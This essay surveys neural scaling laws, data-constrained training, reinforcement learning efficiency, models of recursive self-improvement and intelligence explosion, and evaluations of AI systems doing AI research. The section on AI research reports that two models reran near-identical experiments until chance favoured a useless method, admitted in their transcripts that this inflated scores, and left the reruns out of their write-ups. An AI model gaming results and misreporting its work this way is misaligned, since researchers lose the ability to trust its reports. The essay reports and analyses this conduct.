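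Both laws were meant for developers with limited computation and unlimited text, which no longer describes the situation well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now often use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. It also cites estimates that the computation used for training grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. Newer laws therefore distinguish new text from text already used to train the model.

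### Theories of the exponent

One theory starts from the curse of dimension, which also governs the minimax rates for smooth functions. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed that a network in effect fits a smooth function on a surface with *d* dimensions, so its loss should fall with an exponent of about 4/*d* as the network grows. The prediction worked well in experiments where they controlled the dimension. For language, the implied dimension depends heavily on which curve one uses. Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions, while Chinchilla's 0.34 implies about 12.

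Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested instead that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most common. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to link the exponents for data and model size. If the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1 + α), and a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, then a model trained on *D* tokens learns about *D*^(1/(1 + α)) skills. The loss from the rarer skills it hasn't learned shrinks as *D* grows, with an exponent of α/(1 + α). If the model's size is the limit instead, the exponent is α. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for model size therefore predicts 0.25 for data. Hoffmann's published value was 0.28, but a later refit of the same measurements gave 0.37.

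In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent from the text itself. Words give clues about later words, but the clues weaken with distance, and a model needs a lot of text to tell a weak clue from chance. If the strength of the clues falls as distance to the power −β (a different β from Chinchilla's), *P* tokens let the model use clues up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls as distance to the power −γ, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of γ/(2β). For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.3, four times as much text doubles the usable distance and cuts the reducible loss by 19 percent.

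The prediction closely matched the learning curves of two kinds of transformer on a set of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. It has no fitted parameters, although measuring γ requires a trained model. Both datasets are small, and the theory assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable distance.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponent hardly depends on the text. They attribute it to softmax, the operation that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. On their account, as the predictions approach certainty, softmax makes the corrections during training shrink in a way that gives an exponent of 1/3, whatever the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives this view some support. Models trained to predict random walks followed power laws about as closely as models of language did, so a power law in the loss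 doesn't prove that there is one in the data. Liu and Gore point out that 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to 1/3, but that range is too wide to exclude many theories. Cagnetta and colleagues have the stronger evidence so far, because they predicted different learning curves from measurements of different texts.

### How far a fixed dataset can go

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They compared training recipes on 200 million tokens of web text by the loss each would approach as computation grew without limit.

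The standard approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both help at first, but the model then begins to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss was 3.75 nats.

Much stronger *weight decay*, which constantly pulls every parameter toward zero, prevented this. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the model grew, according to

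loss = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43

with *N* in billions. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues trained several models with 300 million parameters on the same text, each with a different random start and reading order, and averaged their predictions. The average of three models beat the 3.43 limit for a single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that a text offers several clues to the same answer and that each model happens to learn different ones. Letting each model overfit slightly more improved the average further.

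| Recipe | Loss with unlimited computation | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | – |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last row relies on extrapolating to infinitely many models and to infinite size. But five models that were actually trained, each with 1.4 billion parameters, together did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text.

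A small final model can also keep most of the gain. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text generated by eight models of its size, kept 83 percent of the benefit of combining the eight. Text from just one such model also helped a new model of the same size outperform the one that generated it. As with the parity problem, computation made the existing information easier to use.

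The recipes also worked on a more practical task. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6 percent on three maths tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one copy trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For all three recipes, the loss fell toward a floor between 1.89 and 1.96, with an exponent between 0.23 and 0.24. The better recipes therefore have the same effect as multiplying the data by a constant, and don't change the rate of improvement. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes 18 to 20 times as much data (2^(1/0.24) to 2^(1/0.23)). If web text keeps growing by 3 percent a year, that much growth will take about a century. The 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency removes about a third of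 the reducible loss.

### Later work on repeated text

Xu and colleagues found that Chinchilla's formula fails when models train repeatedly on a limited text. Across 20 combinations of model size and dataset, extra text helped large models more than small ones. The formula implies that it helps them equally, because it adds separate terms for data and model size. A formula that links the two terms predicted the losses on a larger dataset with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's. For models already trained with strong weight decay, training on copies of the text with random words hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

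*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier recipe for training on repeated text could give worse results with more computation. On 100 million tokens, the recipe's predicted loss fell to 3.35 nats and then rose. The recipe kept settings such as weight decay fixed, although their best values change with model size and the number of repetitions. Rules for adjusting these settings reduced the loss to 3.27 with the same computation, and combining models brought it below 3.20 with ten times the computation.

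Training data doesn't have to come from people to be useful. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a model first learned to predict patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the model for ordinary text better than training on 1.6 billion tokens from the web.

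### Learning from reward

After learning to predict text, leading models go through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, and a program checks the result. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information models receive in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token of text can provide up to about 16 bits, and provides about 3 once the model knows the language well. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that is marked only as a success or a failure provides at most one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 percent, the average is 0.08 bits. Models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt at hard problems, so they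 received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, which is less than about 1/30,000 of the rate in pretraining. A task that takes a person over an hour might require a million tokens and still provide at most one bit.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty online comment is rarely useful.

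*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post that describes itself as speculative, develops this second point. Reinforcement learning often turns a model that barely manages a task into one that nearly always succeeds within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and ten steps are sometimes enough for large gains. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though it provides information at every token. The post's explanation is that most of that information is unrelated to success and acts as noise.

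This seems right, and a few bits of evidence may be enough. Choosing the best of a thousand strategies that a model already has takes about ten bits. But the model must already use that strategy occasionally, or there is no success to reward. The post agrees that reinforcement learning could not teach a model a language from scratch.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also compared two charts of how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on a maths contest. Letting the model use 100 times more computation to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take between 4,000 and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord settled on 10,000, which fits a later chart where that much more reinforcement learning raised the score from 26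 to 88 percent. On this estimate, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves the score as much as 100 times more computation per answer.

Early reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training because it used only a small fraction of the computation spent on pretraining. Once the two cost about the same, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies most of the total training cost by ten. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further increases became unaffordable.

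Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers account for much of the gain, but considers the evidence for the 10,000 figure weak because it comes from a few points on a company's charts. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one smaller study, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a common one, and doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000 figure to 100.

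The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Because the price per token was higher in December, the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year, though cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than on real work.

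Models kept improving rapidly in 2026, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Those scores don't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effects of better algorithms or larger models, so they can't establish whether Ord's slope still holds.

### How much data people need

People seem to learn from far less data than leading AI models do. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as many.

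Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance, but the genome holds only about 700 megabytes, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, while the parameters of a large model take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution probably supplied the learning method and its goals, but that a person still has to learn most of the content.

Even so, a small genome could replace a great deal of data. The formula for finite classes gives a bound of about 69 examples per bit, so one megabyte of suitable innate structure would remove over 500 million examples from the bound. This is a worst-case bound for yes-or-no questions, not an estimate for brains, but it shows that we can't use the size of the genome to determine how much evolution contributed.

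People also learn from sight. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, about 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. Much of this visual data is redundant. Patel notes that people born blind have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which makes it unlikely that visual data explain most of the gap.

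Another possible explanation is the brain's size. It has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the parameters of the largest models, and larger models need less data. Patel replies that by Chinchilla's formula, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. When a developer divides computation optimally, the formula's terms for data and model size are about equal. Removing the size term lets the data term nearly double, which at an exponent of 0.28 reduces the data needed by a factor of about nine. This formula describes models that read each text once, and the newer recipes do better with repeated text. But even a further fivefold reduction would leave a gap of at least a factor of a thousand.

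Comparing people and programs on a single task can mislead because adults bring prior knowledge to it. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when its ladders, enemies and other familiar objects were disguised. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. On *Private Eye*, where points are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100, while people scored nearly 70,000.

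The gap between human and machine learning is harder to explain away in driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes this partly to the small computers that fit in cars. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no known general algorithm could train on 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. His comparison gives the machine the same head start as the teenager, so it is better evidence than the mileage that current methods lack something.

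The gap also depends on what counts as learning. A trained language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in its prompt. But according to Patel, developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules to make a skill reliable, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. A company can afford to train a model this inefficiently because it trains the model once and then runs many copies.

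### Extrapolating the curves

The scaling laws disagree about how much more text a given improvement takes.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.37 | 6.5 times |
| Liu and Gore's theory | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.23 to 0.24 | 18 to 20 times |
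| Xu and colleagues | 0.125 | 256 times |

Much of the difference comes from the floor. For an infinitely large model, Xu and colleagues' formula has a floor of only 0.306 nats, or 0.44 bits per token, which would make text almost perfectly predictable. A lower floor leaves more loss to remove, so fitting the same measurements requires a smaller exponent. A curve with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.3 stays within 0.01 nats of theirs over the range they tested, 100 to 400 million tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, their curve gives a loss of 1.02 nats and the alternative gives 1.94.

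Even a perfectly measured curve would describe only the methods that produced it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the standard recipe could not reduce loss below 3.75 nats on 200 million tokens, but other recipes reduced it much further with the same tokens. Choosing the data more carefully can also change the shape of the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who made error fall faster than a power law this way.

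A fitted curve is good evidence of how fast current methods improve, at least near the range measured, but it does not limit what untried methods could achieve. The lower bounds of learning theory apply to every method, but nobody has shown that natural text is one of the hard cases used to prove them.

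## Models of how fast a self-improving learner can go

The scaling curves describe learning methods that people designed. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines did the designing. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call it *recursive self-improvement* when a system helps produce a successor that is better at producing further successors.

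Good treats designing a better machine as a matter of thinking. But AI models get most of their abilities from data, and researchers usually have to try a new training method to find out whether it works. If each improvement requires new observations, a more intelligent designer can make progress faster only by gathering them faster or by learning more from each one. Good didn't discuss how much faster that progress would be.

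Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. One argument for a low *k* is that many tasks need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky argues for a high *k* from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so large gains in intelligence don't seem to need exponentially growing effort.

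### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In November 2017 Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, published an essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. In his view, the human brain is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's brain is specialised for being an octopus.

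Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no patterns, while ours has many. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance suits one particular coin, but the formula from the urn example can estimate the frequency of any coin, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does almost as well as a rule given the frequency from the start. A person can also spot a repeating sequence, which the formula can't. Yudkowsky is right, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people.

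Chollet's better argument was that a mind develops together with its body and surroundings, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Yudkowsky accepted that a general learner needs some experience of a specific problem, but pointed out that "some" may mean three days instead of three decades. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. But the rules of Go are completely known, so the program could produce its experience by calculation. The example is evidence that learning can be fast in fields like this, but it is little evidence about fields where experience has to come from outside the computer.

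They also disagreed about bottlenecks. Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts hold it back, and that this is why science progresses at a steady pace despite better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent pace of science but blamed human institutions. He added that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. So he too expected bottlenecks to cancel most of the gain, but he disagreed with Chollet about how much would be left.

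### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but denies that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and finds the evidence for it thin. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing were still available. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, assumed that improvement gets easier as systems become more capable. He cited Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, and took the effort involved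 to be roughly constant. But the research effort that went into each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

That figure also illustrates Thorstad's second objection, that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad attributes the decline to the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

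AI could offset this difficulty by supplying more research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a common model of this, adapted from the economics of growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling *A* then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and

d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β)

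Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. λ measures how much research speeds up when researchers are added, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. The history of drugs and chips shows that β is above zero, but Thorstad's argument works only if β is at least as large as λ.

Thorstad's third and fourth objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. Mines, power plants and chip factories take time to build. These are good reasons to doubt growth over many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold gain would still be enormous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

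Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponentially more computation has brought only linear gains in Elo rating. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. The objection therefore depends on the choice of scale for intelligence, and nobody has found a reason to prefer one scale over another.

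### A toy model with observations

The economic model has no term for data. A similar toy model can include it. Let capability be

*I* = *N*^*r*

where *N* is the number of observations the system has learned from. If capability means 1 divided by the reducible loss, then *r* is the exponent that researchers fit to learning curves, and several of their fits put it near 1/4. Doubling capability then takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many observations.

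Suppose the system gathers observations at a rate of *a* × *I*^φ. If φ is 0, capability doesn't affect the rate. If φ is 1, a system twice as capable gathers observations twice as fast. Since *N* = *I*^(1/*r*), the chain rule gives

d*I*/d*t* = *r* × *N*^(*r* − 1) × d*N*/d*t* = *a* × *r* × *I*^(1 + φ − 1/*r*)

Growth is exponential when the final exponent is 1, and faster than exponential only if φ exceeds 1/*r*. The table assumes that the first doubling of capability takes a year and that *r* is 1/4, which makes this threshold 4.

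| φ | When capability doubles, data arrive | Next doubling takes | Time to become eight times as capable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | at the same rate | 16 years | 273 years |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 8 years | 73 years |
| 3 | 8 times as fast | 2 years | 7 years |
| 4 | 16 times as fast | 1 year | 3 years |
| 5 | 32 times as fast | 6 months | 1 year and 9 months |

In the last row, the doubling times halve each time, so the formula gives infinite capability after two years.

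Any value for φ is guesswork. The value is close to zero for text written by people, who don't write faster because a model has improved. It could be much higher for experiments that machines run, since a more capable system could earn money, buy equipment and run more copies of itself. But a value above 4 would mean each doubling of capability multiplies the rate of experiments by more than 16, which seems hard to sustain with physical equipment.

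The result changes a great deal if the system also improves its own inductive bias. A one-off improvement matters least. If a better training recipe makes each observation as useful as five, as the best recipe of Kim and colleagues roughly did, every time in the table shrinks by a factor of five, but the ratio between successive doubling times stays the same.

If the learning method keeps improving, the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth changes. Suppose each observation is worth *I*^ψ observations to a system of capability *I*. Growth is then faster than exponential if φ + ψ exceeds 1/*r*. With φ = 1 and *r* = 1/4, this requires each doubling of capability to multiply the value of an observation by more than eight.

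A better method could also change *r*. If *r* were 1/2, the threshold for φ would fall from 4 to 2. In the best case, the learner can halve its uncertainty with every observation, like the baker who always tests the middle of the remaining temperature range. If capability means precision, capability then doubles with each observation, and any φ above zero is enough. Most of the disagreement about speed is about whether AI researchers, human or artificial, will keep finding methods with better exponents.

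### What the measure of capability hides

Whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends on the scale used to measure it. In the row where φ is 4, *I* grows exponentially but its logarithm grows only linearly. Whether growth reaches infinity by a certain date depends less on the scale. In the row where φ is 5, *I* and its logarithm both become infinite after two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if one measure reaches infinity by a certain date, so does the other, provided that neither can grow without limit unless the other does.

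They can disagree if one of them has a ceiling. Here, *I* is 1 divided by the reducible loss, so it becomes infinite when the reducible loss reaches zero. The system would then predict its data as well as anything could, but it still could not predict the outcome of a coin toss. The time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, roughly the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, has a similar weakness. It has grown exponentially in recent years, but an infinite value would only mean that the system never fails at the kinds of task in the test.

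Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn the question into something engineers can measure. If d*I*/d*t* is always at least *aI*^*p*, with *p* above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

*T* = *I*(0)^(1 − *p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1))

If capability *I* never grows faster than *aI*^*p*, with *p* at most 1 and *a* bounded, it stays finite at every date. The last row of the table has *p* = 2, a starting capability of 1 and *a* = 1/2 per year, so capability becomes infinite after two years, as before. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating *p* from records of power use, data and benchmark scores, and derive limits on growth from a data centre's electricity supply.

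The mathematics is sound, but the measurement is doubtful. They state that *p* doesn't depend on how one rescales the losses on individual benchmarks. With a single benchmark, however, a suitable rescaling turns *I* into its logarithm, which changes *p* from 1 to 0 for a system that grows exponentially. Capability also can't become infinite on the scale they recommend, because that scale measures how far a system's losses lie above their floors.

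### The time each round takes

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a successor before it can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain.

If each generation takes six months, only finitely many generations happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite, however large the gains are. It can become infinite by some date only if the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite sum, even though they also shrink toward zero.

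Ray Solomonoff used such a shrinking series in 1985. If computer speed doubles in two years and the researchers are themselves programs, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This is unrealistic because building chip factories and training models will always take some minimum time. Once each generation takes that minimum time, a fixed percentage gain per generation produces exponential growth, perhaps at a very high rate. In the paper's forecast, growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, settles into this faster exponential, and finally levels off.

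Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much a small share of delayed neutrons can slow growth. In 1942 the reactor's neutrons increased by only 0.06 percent per generation and doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of them came late, from the decay of other fission products. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had produced the same gain alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an experiment that takes years could slow a whole research programme if later steps depend on its result.

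Early measurements aren't enough to determine which kind of growth is under way. If capability rose by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if that pattern continued.

### Self-modification that destroys learnability

An agent that rewrites its own learning process can also become worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The agent adds a higher power whenever doing so raises its measure of success on the data it has. A polynomial of degree *d* can produce any labelling of *d* + 1 points, so each step raises the VC dimension by one. If the degree has no limit, the agent can eventually fit any labels, and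 the PAC guarantee no longer holds.

Their theorem assumes i.i.d. examples and considers one kind of self-modification at a time. Under these conditions, a guarantee for every distribution survives exactly when the set of all rules the agent could ever reach has a fixed limit on its capacity. Limiting each stage separately is not enough, because an agent could move through classes of one rule each and still be able to reach every possible rule.

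Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and the new capacity stays below a cap that depends on the number of examples. The margin protects against luck, because an agent that tries 1,000 useless rules on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases will typically find one that gets 55 percent right.

The theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee. Large neural networks generalise well without such a guarantee, so an agent that exceeds the cap may still learn. The theorem is also stated in terms of examples rather than time, so it sets no limit on speed.

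### Training on one's own output

A system might try to avoid waiting for data by generating its own. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that this achieves nothing if each model only learns to imitate the previous one, because perfect imitation would leave the model unchanged and imperfect imitation makes it drift.

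Suppose a model expects a coin to land heads 75 percent of the time. It generates 100 tosses, and its successor adopts the frequency of heads in those tosses. If each successor repeats this process, the model will eventually always predict the same side, and there is a one in four chance that this side is tails. Researchers call this kind of decay *model collapse*.

Adding outside data can prevent it, even if the share of outside data keeps shrinking. In a simple model, each generation of training reduces the error by a fraction equal to that share. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 generations. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of it remains forever. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that the share must stay above some minimum. They also admit that a preference for short programs doesn't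 get around the data-processing inequality, and describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem".

Zenil and colleagues argue that a system needs some signal, other than its own output, to tell better from worse. An experiment, a program's tests or a proof checker can supply that signal, so people don't have to. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis. But that term covers any system that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or rules, and the researchers say that the developers of Fable and Astra already use such methods. Their conclusion therefore doesn't rule out self-improvement in the leading systems.

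The paper also reports a test of 26 models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of digits. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gives a simple counting formula a tenth of its starting weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits behind that formula. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. This is fair evidence that these models don't predict as such a mixture would, but it has little bearing on how fast any system can improve.

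*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, supports the point about outside signals. It found that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the signal is more reliable. It is strongest with formal proof checkers and weakest when a model judges its own work. Nearly all the papers describe systems that improve against a fixed standard while people review the results.

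### Less work or more workers

Progress can speed up without recursive self-improvement. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of information. A chess expert may see at once what a novice has to calculate. A system with low grasp can still succeed through "grind", which means doing a large amount of work.

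The task can itself be building a better AI system. When a system helps build its successor, *recursive gain* is positive if the successor needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or can make a bigger improvement with the same resources and information. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one successor to the next.

Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, but the amount of work done per month triples each time. If the first improvement takes a year, the second takes eight months and the third a little over five. Progress accelerates, but the process fails Sunehag's test because each improvement is harder than the last. Something like this may be happening now. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, recorded 7.38 billion changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year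 earlier, as people and coding agents worked together. The acceleration would last only as long as the work done per month grew faster than the work needed for each improvement.

The definition also depends on whose work one counts. When agents take over programming and experiments, human effort per improvement can fall while machine computation rises. This change speeds up progress if human effort was the bottleneck.

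### AI systems that do AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Epoch AI judged the results against a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for that reduces the figure to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

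Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance made a useless method look better, the same kind of luck that Wang and colleagues' safeguard is meant to exclude. They acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, so researchers had to check every result. Newer models did better but still fell short of the human paper, even though their training data probably included it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

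Fable 5 did far better when the company Prime Intellect asked 18 models to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent.

No model found a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The better ones ran more careful experiments, repeated borderline results and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. A separate program accepted a record only if the average of eight training runs beat the target by a margin. The model couldn't choose the random starts for these runs, so it couldn't set a record by rerunning an experiment and reporting the luckiest result.

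The two tests differ in difficulty as well as in how results were checked, since improving a recipe is easier than inventing a method. Both measured models from mid-2026 that stronger ones have since replaced. Together they suggest that AI can already speed up research where results can be scored quickly and reliably. They give less support for AI working alone where someone still has to judge whether a result is real.

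### Mathematics without a shortage of data

Mathematics gives a learner a very reliable signal. A theorem follows from axioms, so proving it requires no new observations, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. A system can therefore try a proof, learn whether it works and try again as fast as its computers allow. In the toy model, checked attempts take the place of observations, and more computers can produce more attempts without waiting for the outside world.

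In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean community verified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finding the proof took a great deal of reasoning but no new observations of the world.

Sunehag discusses another case, from September 2026, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, roughly 650 times as many as Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood. Sunehag asks whether such a proof improves anyone's understanding or is only laborious work. Within a day, someone used a language model to inspect the Lean version of the proof and prove a further result from it, so at least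 part of the work was reusable.

Proof checking doesn't remove the limits on computation, because a short proof may exist that no known method can find in a reasonable time. It also can't confirm that a set of equations describes the world. In AI research, it helps with the parts that are mathematics. In 2022, for example, an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computation in training. But no proof checker can determine whether a new training method will make a model better at unfamiliar tasks, so researchers still have to train the model and test it.
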